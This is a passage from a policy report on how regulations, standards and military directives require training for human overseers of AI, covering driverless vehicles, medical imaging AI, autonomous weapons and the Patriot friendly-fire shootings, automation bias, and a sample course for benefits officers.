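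The call for evidence also raised the question of training a "user-in-charge", who sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving car and may look away from the road. This person isn't really an overseer while the car drives itself, but must take over after a warning. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives the person at least ten seconds to respond. That time only helps if the car's system detects early enough that a human must take over, which the system in Uber's car failed to do.

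For now, a company can run a pilot without a safety driver if it gets special permission. It needs an incident plan that covers, among other things, how to stop a vehicle, move it when damaged and get trapped passengers out. It also needs up-to-date training documents that include parts of that plan. Before the service starts, officials read the paperwork and then visit the site to see whether staff follow the procedures. The company can lose its permission if it later breaches the conditions.

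The department is much less specific about training itself. It suggests "appropriate training programs" as evidence, covering the automated driving system and security culture. It gives more detail on health, suggesting that a UK-registered doctor assess employees whose fitness affects safety. It also suggests background checks and plans for managing fatigue. Operators should keep maintenance records for at least 15 months, but the list of evidence about staff gives no minimum period for keeping training records.

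The UK has a separate code for trials with a safety driver. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) called for a "suitably licensed and trained" person to supervise the vehicle at all times, and for companies to include that training in their safety case, a documented argument that the trial is safe. It also suggested using more than one safety driver, which Uber had stopped doing before the Tempe crash. The code is guidance, but a court may consider a company's failure to follow it. The department revised the code in June 2026 to simplify and clarify what it expects of safety drivers, according to its page *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019, since updated).

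Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* explains that automated passenger services in the UK have their own permits, under regulations in force since 15 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* reports that safety drivers must hold a taxi or private hire licence during the piloting period. The licence is useful evidence that someone is fit to carry the public, but it does little to show whether they know when the software is likely to fail.

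### Japan's supervisors and China's safety officers

Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023. These services use Level 4 automation, which means the vehicle drives itself within set conditions and doesn't need a human to take over. A company needs permission from the local public safety commission and must appoint a "specified automated operation supervisor", who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely.

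This supervisor doesn't need a driving licence, because they aren't a backup driver, but they must be physically able to do the job. Remote supervisors must check that the monitoring equipment works and stop the service if it doesn't. After a crash, they must alert the emergency services, report to the police and send someone to the scene. The company must train its supervisors and the staff it sends out, mainly so that they can carry out these legal duties. Japanese law also requires the vehicle's user to keep data on how the automated system operated. This data could help investigators reconstruct a crash, but it wouldn't show much about how well the supervisor had learned the job.

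The first such service, in the town of Eiheiji, had one remote supervisor for three slow electric carts. One person can manage this if the carts can stop safely by themselves and only one has a problem. If two crash at once, for example after an earthquake, the supervisor has to decide which to deal with first, and would be wise to practise making that decision.

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines on safety in automated transport services in late 2023. They expect more traditional driving skills than Japan does. Safety officers should:

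- hold the occupational qualification for the type of transport, such as taxi driving;
- know traffic law, the automated driving system and the route;
- be able to take over the vehicle in an emergency.

Buses need a driver or safety officer on board, and lorries generally do too. Fully automated taxis may use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. Companies should also prepare and rehearse emergency plans. In a crash or system failure, the vehicle should save at least the previous 90 seconds of operating data.

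California's rules have no equivalent of the one-to-three ratio. But the ratio is a crude limit, since three taxis in heavy rain could need more help than ten on a quiet estate. California's approach could produce better or worse staffing than the ratio, depending on whether officials challenge a company's calculations or simply file them.

### How the FDA treats training

The FDA regulates medical devices but generally has no power over how doctors practise medicine, so it treats training mainly as part of the product. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, the FDA asks manufacturers to design hazards out where they can, and then to add protective measures such as alarms. Instructions and training come last, because people forget them or don't follow them.

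The FDA then wants the manufacturer to test the finished design on people like its future users. Participants attempt the critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake could cause serious harm. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. They should get the same training as real users, then wait perhaps an hour or several days so that they have time to forget some of it. If most real users will get no training, the participants shouldn't get any either.

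This is a better test of a course than a quiz at the end of it. But it can miss less common mistakes. If a share $p$ of users would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is

$$1-(1-p)^{15}.$$

This is about 79% for a mistake that one user in ten makes, and about 54% if one in twenty makes it.

A human-factors test mainly checks whether people can use the device as intended. A radiologist might open the right scan and understand the alert but still accept the AI's wrong conclusion. For some imaging tools, the FDA also reviews studies of how accurately doctors read scans with the AI's help. Neither kind of study certifies the individual radiologists who later use the tool.

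Software that alerts doctors to a suspected brain bleed falls under a more specific federal regulation, which requires the manufacturer's labelling to describe the intended user and training on how to use the software appropriately. The regulation doesn't oblige the hospital to provide that training. A hospital that skips the training may be using the software in conditions quite different from those in which the manufacturer tested it.

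The FDA can restrict a device to people with particular training or experience if it finds this necessary for safe and effective use. Congress has gone further for mammography, where federal rules cover the doctor as well as the equipment. Doctors who interpret mammograms must generally read at least 960 examinations every two years and take continuing education. They also need eight hours of training before they interpret a new type of mammography on their own.

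An AI tool that marks suspicious areas on an ordinary digital mammogram is probably not a new type of mammography under that rule, so the eight hours of training may not apply. Still, the rule shows that, when Congress wants it to, the US can nationally regulate the competence of people who read medical images.

### Automation bias in decision support

Under a 2016 statute, software that advises health professionals isn't regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images, so the brain-bleed tool can't qualify. Another is that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

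In its 2022 guidance on these conditions, the FDA considered automation bias more likely when software gives one answer instead of several options, and when a doctor has to decide quickly. A system that warns of sepsis and calls for immediate treatment, for example, leaves little time to check its reasoning.

The FDA relaxed the guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It remained concerned about urgent decisions, because a doctor may not have time to review the recommendation independently.

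The relaxation is reasonable for some tools. If only one drug is the accepted treatment, listing three worse alternatives wouldn't make the doctor's review more independent. But a single recommendation can be wrong because the patient's record is wrong, and a doctor who gets used to good recommendations may stop checking the record.

To address automation bias, the FDA mainly advises developers to tell doctors the software's purpose, the data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in validation. It doesn't require hospitals to teach doctors about the bias. A product that fails one of the statute's conditions for exemption is still regulated as a device, even if its users are trained. Under UK and California privacy law, by contrast, a reviewer's knowledge can change the legal status of a decision.

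### What hospitals are advised to teach

Hospitals got more direct advice in September 2025 from the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. Their joint guidance on responsible use of AI has seven elements, one of which is education and training.

The recommendations for hospitals include training for each role on the purpose and limits of the AI tools that staff use. They also include general AI education, so that staff share a basic vocabulary, and guidance on where to find information about a tool and the hospital's policy on it. For example, a radiologist could learn which bleeds the software tends to miss, while a nurse who only sees its alerts could learn what an alert means and whom to call.

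The guidance also includes monitoring a tool's quality after it goes into use and confidentially reporting safety events, both of which could make this training much better. For example, if several hospitals report that the software misses small bleeds near the skull, trainers can show radiologists those scans. Without such reports, a course is likely to repeat the manufacturer's list of limitations.

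The guidance is voluntary. It doesn't set a minimum number of training hours or require an examination, and a hospital won't lose its accreditation just for declining to follow it. The Joint Commission also planned detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification in responsible AI. It could give hospitals a much stronger reason to follow the guidance by adding it to its accreditation standards, because many hospitals use accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

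### Regulating the person or the product

The two sectors differ for good reason. Doctors already need years of education and a licence, and patients can sue them for negligence. Making an experienced radiologist prove again that they can read a head scan would be wasteful. Supervising a robotaxi remotely is a new job, and without specific rules a company could hire almost anyone with a driving licence.

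A medical licence does not show that a radiologist knows how a particular AI tool fails, and the taxi licence that British safety drivers need does not show that they know how a particular driverless system fails. In California, a remote assistant must be trained and assessed before sending a driverless car guidance about a blocked lane. No comparable federal requirement applies to a radiologist who starts using an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds, although a mistake could be just as deadly.

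Hospitals could copy California's list of who is certified for which task, but doing this for every tool would take a lot of staff time. In a hospital where 200 doctors each use 12 AI tools, half an hour of training and assessment per tool would add up to 1,200 hours. It would make more sense to start with the two or three tools where a missed error could kill someone, which would take 200 to 300 hours.

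Transport regulators could learn from the FDA. Before approving a driverless service, they could ask the company to train a group of ordinary recruits, wait a few days and then test them on simulated emergencies. If several recruits failed, the company would have to improve the course or redesign the controls. Simulations for test drivers should last long enough to bore them, since Uber's operator had her eyes off the road after a long uneventful stretch.

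## What must armed forces teach the operators of autonomous weapons?

US military policy requires each armed service to certify that it has trained the operators of its autonomous weapons. Operators and their commanders must also understand what the weapons can and can't do. The policy sets no test that operators must pass, and the international commitments are even vaguer.

### Two duties in the US directive

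The US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department, which now also uses the name Department of War (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include many homing missiles, attack only targets that an operator has chosen.

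Each service must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that they can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and obey the law of war. It must also set up training, and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and what its limits are under realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to defeat the system.

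The second duty is the more useful one. A crew that has only seen a weapon on a clear test range knows little about what it does when someone jams its sensors or sends up decoys. The duty also covers commanders, who may decide whether to switch on an automatic mode. But the certificate covers only operators and records only that they completed the course, so a service can truthfully certify a soldier who would trust every target the weapon picked. The directive doesn't mention automation bias or define "periodically".

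It counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as causes of weapon failure, and services must minimise such failures. A service would therefore struggle to argue that it was not responsible for a confused crew.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been in the directive since 2012. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that the 2023 revision left it unchanged, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clear up the directive's ambiguities. Without knowing how much judgement is appropriate, nobody can say whether a course teaches enough of it. The department did soften what it promised about testing and training. The earlier text, as amended in 2017, said that they "will ensure" that weapons perform properly (Department of Defense, 2017). In 2023 the department promised only "sufficient confidence", which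 is more honest because no course can guarantee how a crew will behave in combat.

### Where training enters the approval process

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The first review covers the design but not training. At the second, the officials must verify that the training, procedures and controls "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise judgement, and that operators and commanders have adequate training and use it.

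The word "demonstrated" is the closest the directive comes to requiring a performance test. A service could meet this requirement by putting newly trained crews through an exercise that mixes hostile targets with friendly aircraft and counting how many wrong engagements they stop. It could also do so by showing the officials a sensible syllabus and a few successful firings, because the directive lets them decide what is good enough.

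By the second review, the service has usually spent most of the development money. If crews can't tell what the weapon is about to do, adding a week to the course will be far cheaper than redesigning the display. The FDA puts design ahead of training for medical devices, which suggests studying how crews will use a weapon well before that review.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review altogether:

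- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises while they defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The services still have to train and certify the operators of these weapons, but the three officials don't check the result. This is most worrying for the first group. According to Just Security, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how crews use them. Little besides the operators' orders and training prevents such a weapon from choosing its own targets, so their training deserves more outside scrutiny than usual, though it may well get less.

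The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but not the duty to certify operators. Congress now requires the department to notify it within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It would be sensible for the notice to include what the operators had learned before they received the weapon.

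### A policy due for revision

The 2023 text may be out of date. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this schedule as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline has passed, so anyone relying on the training clauses should check for a newer version.

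The memorandum also ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff on what current AI can and can't do. This general training might teach a missile crew that AI makes mistakes, but not which friendly aircraft their own radar tends to confuse with a missile.

Congress may write some of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require ways to stop a weapon, adequate monitoring data and records of how the weapon selected targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the draft doesn't explain what human judgement would look like. That seems fair, because the requirements mostly describe the machine and don't specify what its operator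 must know. The most valuable part of the draft for trainers is a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would give them real cases to teach from.

The directive's exclusion of systems that aren't weapons may matter more than its wording. Analysts who use a separate AI tool to find targets may have no training rights or duties under it, even if the targets they approve are bombed. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the department adopted that view, the duty to train operators could cover those analysts too.

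### British policy and international commitments

The UK's main policy, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers military AI of all kinds, and its directive binds the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, summarises its standard as "appropriate human oversight". JSP 936 puts into practice the ministry's 2022 AI principles, which require the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. That should include an analyst whose software only suggests targets. But "appropriately" is no more exact than the American "appropriate levels", and each part of the armed forces has to work out what its own people need to learn.

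The US launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree that they should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This describes the goal better than the US's own binding Directive 3000.09, which doesn't spell out a commitment on automation bias. But the declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors.

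At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, states agreed in the expert group's 2023 report that, to comply with international law, they should, when necessary, "provide appropriate training and instructions for human operators". The same passage lists limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on the duration, area and scale of its use. It doesn't specify what the training should cover, and a state could argue that a simple weapon made training unnecessary.

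In November 2023 governments asked the expert group to work out elements of a possible agreement, without deciding what legal form it would take. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft the text. They again left open whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", November 2026). No state has therefore taken on a new duty to train operators. The experts could borrow the declaration's language on automation bias, since many of the governments taking part have already accepted it.

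### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that combines a radar with missile launchers. It can classify an object in the sky and, in automatic mode, fire at it unless the crew intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as a radar-seeking missile. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't working, and the battery lacked the communications that might have helped it get a second opinion. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired. Both men in the Tornado died. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot crew were fully trained, but that their course had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

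On 2 April another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Commanders told the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", apparently without realising that in automatic mode the system would then fire by itself. They needed to know how their own equipment worked in that mode, and a general warning about trusting machines would hardly have taught them that.

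The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between units. It also found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but the board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in Iraq amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

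Those numbers make it dangerous to trust even very good software. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew trained to expect mostly enemy missiles would not know that false alarms were so common.

The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, and recognised that this would require new software and displays as well as new training. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootings, reached a similar view. He blamed designers for automating tasks without working out what remained for the crew, and the Army for training that consisted largely of set drills. He recommended redesigning the crew's job and training people to a much higher level of expertise, so that they could handle confusing situations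 they hadn't rehearsed.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report for CNAS, Hawley was still worried that the Army relied too much on routine drills and moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. He argued that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Expertise is expensive because an army would have to keep the same people on the same weapon for years and give them regular simulator time.

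Today's directive might not have prevented the shootings. The Army could have certified the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had completed their training. A critic could have objected that a course that neglected false alarms failed the directive's requirement to teach the system's limits under realistic conditions. But a defensive system like Patriot probably falls under the exemption for systems that protect bases from missiles, so the three senior officials might never have reviewed the course.

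### How much judgement fits into a minute

Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that training is irrelevant because an attack can be over before anyone has time to think. They are clearly right about some weapons. If a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 50 seconds. One operator might be able to check one such missile. If 20 arrive together, the operator has two and a half seconds for each, and no course can teach someone to make a careful decision that quickly.

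Defenders of these weapons reply that the important judgement comes earlier, when a commander decides whether to allow automatic fire, where and for how long. The directive supports this view by requiring weapons to keep to the time and area the commander intended, and to break off or ask for more input if they can't. Training can help a lot with the commander's decision. For example, a commander who knows that the system sometimes mistakes returning jets for missiles could turn off automatic fire while friendly aircraft are coming home.

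This reply only partly succeeds. A commander can plan around mistakes the instructors know about, but not around a new one, which the operator may have no time to correct. The reply also stretches the ordinary meaning of human control. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" with autonomous capabilities. That is true only if deciding to activate the weapon counts as being in the loop, because under the directive's definition, an autonomous weapon can then pick its targets without anyone's approval.

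The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado in 2003 had only a minute to decide. That was long enough to doubt the alarm but of little use without a working identification signal or a link to someone who could see more. Teaching them to hold fire whenever they felt unsure would also have been risky, since a real missile might have killed them and others nearby. They needed to know how common false alarms were in that war, and they needed a way to check whether an alarm was real.

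The argument from speed is much weaker for AI that helps plan attacks. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. One person reviewing all of them around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each, while fifty people sharing the work would have had 72 minutes for each. Without an incoming missile to force the pace, commanders choose it when they decide how many targets they want and how many reviewers to assign.

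In the early days of the same war, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. Whether or not AI played a part, an analyst can learn in an afternoon to check the age of a record, and can do so in a few minutes if the commander allows the time.

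## What should the training cover?

An overseer needs to know where a particular AI system goes wrong, how people come to trust it too much, and what to do about a bad output. Most rules that require training leave employers to work out the details. Standards on managing AI give them a method for deciding who needs which skills, but little of the course content.

### NIST's framework and playbook

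The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for US government and industry, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists outcomes an organisation should achieve, and an online Playbook suggests ways to achieve them. Both are voluntary. NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards, so a contract that relies on either should name the version.

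Three of the outcomes bear directly on overseers:

- **GOVERN 2.2:** staff and partners receive training in AI risk management that enables them to do their jobs in line with the organisation's policies and agreements.
- **MAP 3.4:** the organisation defines, assesses and documents how operators and practitioners become proficient with the system's performance and trustworthiness.
- **MAP 3.5:** the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight.

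GOVERN 2.2 is broad enough to include a contractor's staff, who may do much of the reviewing. For this outcome, NIST suggests continuing education on the law, company policy and the harm AI can do. It also suggests telling staff about substantial changes to a system, having them acknowledge the changes, and defining whom they should contact with a concern. Information about changes and contacts would probably help an overseer more than further training on the principles of trustworthy AI.

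An employer could easily misapply NIST's advice to train technical staff and people in oversight roles differently, because NIST groups operators with developers and its examples of oversight roles are legal, compliance and audit. A benefits officer who accepts or rejects fraud flags doesn't fit well in either group. A separate outcome, GOVERN 3.2, helps because it calls for organisations to distinguish people who use a system from people who oversee it, and to set proficiency standards for both.

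MAP 3.4 comes closest to describing a training programme. NIST suggests that organisations identify the skills operators need, write training materials on the system's known limitations, and develop a procedure for certifying people to operate it in a defined context. Operators should also take part in testing under realistic conditions, which would let them see the system's mistakes before they affect anyone.

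NIST's additional advice on generative AI, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Map 3*, is to test human proficiency separately from the AI. Otherwise, a poor overseer can score well just because the AI is accurate. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, someone who approves everything will be right just as often.

NIST seems only half right when it argues in the Playbook that the challenge with experts such as doctors is to use their expertise, not to teach them what the AI can do. A radiologist doesn't need a course in machine learning, but NIST's own suggestion to teach known limitations implies that they need to learn how a particular product fails.

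For MAP 3.5, NIST suggests evaluating whether oversight practices are valid and reliable, and retesting them after extensive changes. This means checking whether the review catches errors and whether two overseers would handle the same case the same way. If ten trained people all miss the same error, the employer should check whether the procedure or the screen is at fault before sending them on another course.

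### The ISO competence clause

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations should manage AI. It defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", which a record of completed training wouldn't show on its own.

Clause 7.2 contains the competence requirement. As the compliance software company Cyberday summarises it, an organisation must decide what competence each relevant role needs and make sure people have it through education, training or experience. It must also act to close any gaps it finds, evaluate whether the action worked, and keep evidence of competence.

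The duty to evaluate is the best part of the clause because an employer that trains its overseers has to consider whether they improved. The US federal memo and Canada's 2023 directive don't clearly require this. But the employer chooses the method, and a feedback form asking whether people enjoyed the course would be a weak way to meet the requirement. It is unclear whether certification auditors would object to such a form.

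The clause has two other limits. Training is only one route to competence, so an employer can decide that an experienced officer needs none, even on a new system. An organisation also sets the boundaries of the management system that the standard applies to, so a customer who sees a 42001 certificate should check that it covers the AI system in question.

Clause 7.2 does not set out what an overseer should learn. ISO's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021) gives such standards a common structure and text, and the certification company DNV describes a nearly identical clause in the standards on quality and environmental management. The clause also has to suit jobs such as factory inspection, so it was unlikely to cover automation bias.

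The European standards bodies adopted 42001 unchanged in March 2026. The national bodies of the UK, Switzerland, Norway and Türkiye are members, so they had to make it a national standard by September 2026. It remains voluntary for companies in those countries.

### The unfinished standard on human oversight

ISO/IEC is drafting a more specific standard, ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The draft covers how people should control and monitor AI, and it applies to all kinds of organisation and throughout a system's life. A 12-week ballot on it opened on 24 November 2025. Germany's standards body still listed it as a draft in May 2026, so an employer should check its status before citing it.

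The final version of 42105 will offer guidance, so companies can follow it selectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that the EU's AI Act will influence standards in this area. The Act lists abilities for overseers, and Brazil's bill has a very similar list. If 42105 follows the Act's list, it will cover the right subjects, but employers will still have to fill in the details for each system.

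Other projects may produce binding wording. An early-stage ISO proposal would set requirements for human-machine teaming when organisations operate AI. In the UK, BSI's draft *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3* contains requirements for human oversight, but mainly addresses organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service.

### Technical limits

An overall accuracy figure is a poor guide to any one case. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and 600 of its last 1,000 flags were right. Of the 1,000 flags, 500 concerned people with a steady salary, and 450 of those were right. The other 500 concerned people with irregular pay, and only 150 of those were right. An officer who knows only that 60% of flags are right will trust the flags on irregular pay twice as much as they should, and trust the rest too little.

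Overseers should therefore learn the error rate for each type of case and the number of cases behind it. If the agency has checked only ten flags on seasonal fishing crews and three were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%, so the officer should learn that the rate for these crews is not yet known.

NIST's Playbook prompts organisations to explain that machine errors may differ from human ones. The fraud tool might interpret a complicated set of company accounts correctly and then mistake a late wage payment for income from a second job. A human colleague who got the accounts right would probably get the wages right too, so the officer may see no reason to check the tool's work on the wages.

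Every system also receives cases unlike those it was tested on. NIST advises organisations to document the conditions that fall outside a system's intended use. A trainer can use that document to list signs that an officer can recognise in a file, such as a foreign payslip, a benefit that started last month or a payroll company new to the tool. The tool may give these claims a score that looks like any other, so the officer has to notice them.

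Confidence scores need particular care. If a scan-reading tool gives a 90% score for a brain bleed, about nine in ten scans with that score should contain one. A tool that meets this standard is "calibrated". But a tool can be calibrated on the developer's data and badly wrong in a hospital where bleeds are rarer. Let $s$ be the score, $\pi_0$ the share of the developer's scans that contained a bleed and $\pi$ the share in the hospital. If bleeds otherwise look the same in both places, the real probability $p$ follows from

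$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

If half of the developer's scans contained a bleed but only a tenth of the hospital's do, a score of 90% means a 50% chance of a bleed at the hospital. Radiologists need a chart that shows, for each range of scores, how often the tool was right in their own hospital, but they don't need to learn the formula.

### Automation bias

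Most people who are told about automation bias will assume that it affects somebody else. A trainer will probably do better by slipping a wrong output into a run of easy cases and then showing trainees how many of them accepted it. The exercise should cover both forms of the bias, so some cases should contain a problem that the AI failed to flag.

NIST's Playbook also mentions selective adherence, which means following a system's advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. An officer might accept a weak fraud flag on a claimant from a poor neighbourhood but question an equally weak flag on a claimant from a rich neighbourhood. Trainers can test for this with pairs of files that differ only in name and address.

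A useful habit is to judge the case before seeing the AI's advice. The overseer reads the file, writes down a provisional decision and the main reason for it, and only then opens the AI's output. If the two differ, the overseer looks for the fact that explains why. This takes longer than reading the advice first, so it makes most sense where errors have serious consequences.

Fraud flags make this habit harder to practise. If the officer's queue contains only flagged claims, the officer already knows the AI's assessment of every file. The agency could mix in ordinary claims without marking them. If one file in four were unflagged, officers would have a third more files to read, but they would have to form their own view of each one. They might also find some fraud that the tool had missed.

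Overseers should also learn what counts as independent evidence. If the tool flagged a claim because payroll data showed a second job, rereading the same data doesn't confirm the job, but a letter from the supposed employer might. The AI's explanation of its own output isn't independent evidence either.

Trainees also need to practise on plenty of correct outputs, including some that look wrong at first, or the course will teach them to override the system when it is right.

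### Intervention

Overseers have to act on errors as well as spot them. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* calls for oversight to be "active and empowered, not symbolic", and training can help by making clear exactly what each person may do without asking permission.

Overriding a single output should be routine. *Competence*, a principle from the international engineering association IEEE, advises organisations to specify when an operator might need to override a system. A written list can't cover every case, but it protects a junior employee who rejects an output that a manager wanted to accept. Trainees should practise on the real software, because people will rarely use an override that takes six screens and a password, even if the policy allows it.

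Stopping the whole system is a bigger decision. The overseer needs to know who can order it, how to do it and what happens to unfinished work. Suppose a clerk halts an AI agent that has paid 23 of 40 suppliers. Unless the clerk knows which 23, a colleague who finishes the job by hand may pay some of them twice.

That is also a problem of handing over control. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes ISO/IEC TS 8200, which the draft oversight standard extends, as a framework for making automated AI systems controllable. According to the AI Standards Hub, work on that specification treats intervention as a "transfer of control" between the AI and a human or other outside agent, and developers should identify the points where a transfer must be possible. Trainees should learn those points and be able to tell whether they or the AI are in control at each one.

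Overseers should escalate a case when they can't judge it themselves. IEEE accepts that an operator need not be an expert in every relevant field, provided they have access to people who are. Training should therefore cover whom to call and what to do while waiting for an answer. In a benefits office, the second may matter more to the claimant, who could go without money for weeks if officers suspend payments in the meantime.

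The overseer should record the AI's output, their own decision and the evidence for it, whether they agree with the AI or override it. A file that contains only overrides can't show how often the overseer accepted an error.

### How the frameworks compare

In the table, a dash means that the provision on training or competence doesn't specify the point. The California privacy regulations and South Korea's act don't explicitly require anyone to train overseers, but an employer may need to do so to comply.

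| Framework | Legal force | Who should learn | Technical limits | Automation bias | Intervention | System-specific or general | Refresher interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI memo, M-25-21 | Binds federal agencies | Operators of high-impact AI | Interpreting output and managing risks | — | Acting on output | System-specific recommended | Periodic; agency decides |
| Canada's directive, 2023 text | Binds federal departments | Staff, depending on impact level | Design and functionality | — | Reviewing and overseeing | System-specific | Recurring at Level IV only |
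| Washington State's facial recognition law | Binds state and local agencies | Operators and people who process the data | What the service can and can't do | — | Acting on output; human review | System-specific | Periodic |
| California's driverless vehicle rules | Bind companies | Remote drivers and assistants | The driving system | — | Escalation, controls and each type of task | System-specific | — |
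| US weapons directive, 2023 text | Binds the Department of Defense | Operators and commanders | Limits under realistic conditions | — | Doctrine and procedures | System-specific | — |
| California's privacy regulations | Bind businesses; duties from January 2027 | Human reviewers | Interpreting output | — | Authority to change the decision | System-specific | — |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binds AI businesses | Supervisors of high-impact AI | — | — | — | — | — |
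| ICO's draft criteria | Draft guidance | Human reviewers | Logic, outputs, limitations and risks | — | Authority to alter the decision | System-specific | — |
| ADGM's guidance | Guidance | Human reviewers | When and how often the system is wrong | Suitable scepticism | Explaining rejections; escalating | System-specific | — |
| IMDA's framework for agents | Voluntary | Overseers of AI agents | Common failures | Caution about an agent's stated reasoning | Evaluating requests for approval | System-specific | On new features and mistakes; no interval |
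| Political declaration on military AI | Non-binding pledge | People who use military AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limits | Yes | Making judgements in context | System-specific | — |
| AI Risk Management Framework and Playbook | Voluntary | Staff, partners, operators and overseers | Known limitations | — | Escalation paths | Both | Regular; no interval |
| International standard 42001 | Voluntary | People whose work affects AI performance | — | — | — | Organisation decides | — |

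None of the binding rules in the table explicitly requires training on automation bias. Only guidance, voluntary advice and a diplomatic pledge address it. None of the frameworks sets a refresher interval in months or years either. Leaving the interval open is defensible, because overseers need retraining more often when a system changes often. But an organization could retrain its staff every five years and still call the training "periodic". A rule that tied retraining to changes in the system would be harder to evade.

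An employer could build a better course by combining frameworks than by following any one. ADGM's guidance is strongest on how often a system is wrong, and California's vehicle rules on practising each type of task.

### An illustrative course for a benefits officer

The course below is an illustration, and no agency or standard prescribes it. It takes about two days and is for an officer who reviews flags from the fraud tool described above, 60% of which are right. The officer either clears each flagged claim or refers it to an investigator. The officer already knows the benefit rules, so the course can concentrate on the tool.

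In two hours on technical limits, the officer learns how often the tool's flags are right for each type of income, which claims fall outside the range it was tested on, and what last year's scores meant in practice. In two hours on automation bias, the officer judges files before opening the tool's reasons and looks for evidence that the tool didn't use. In two hours on intervention, the officer learns to clear a flag, record the reason, report a pattern of errors and ask the duty manager to suspend the tool.

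The session on intervention teaches officers to call the team that runs the tool when at least eight flags in a batch of ten are wrong. Normally 40% of flags are wrong, so if errors are independent, the chance of this is about 1.2%. Such a batch doesn't prove there is a fault, because an office that reviews hundreds of batches will see a few like this by chance.

**Practice cases.** The officer works through 40 closed cases, with names removed, and gets feedback after each one:

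- 14 wrong flags, mostly from known weak spots such as late wages that look like a second job;
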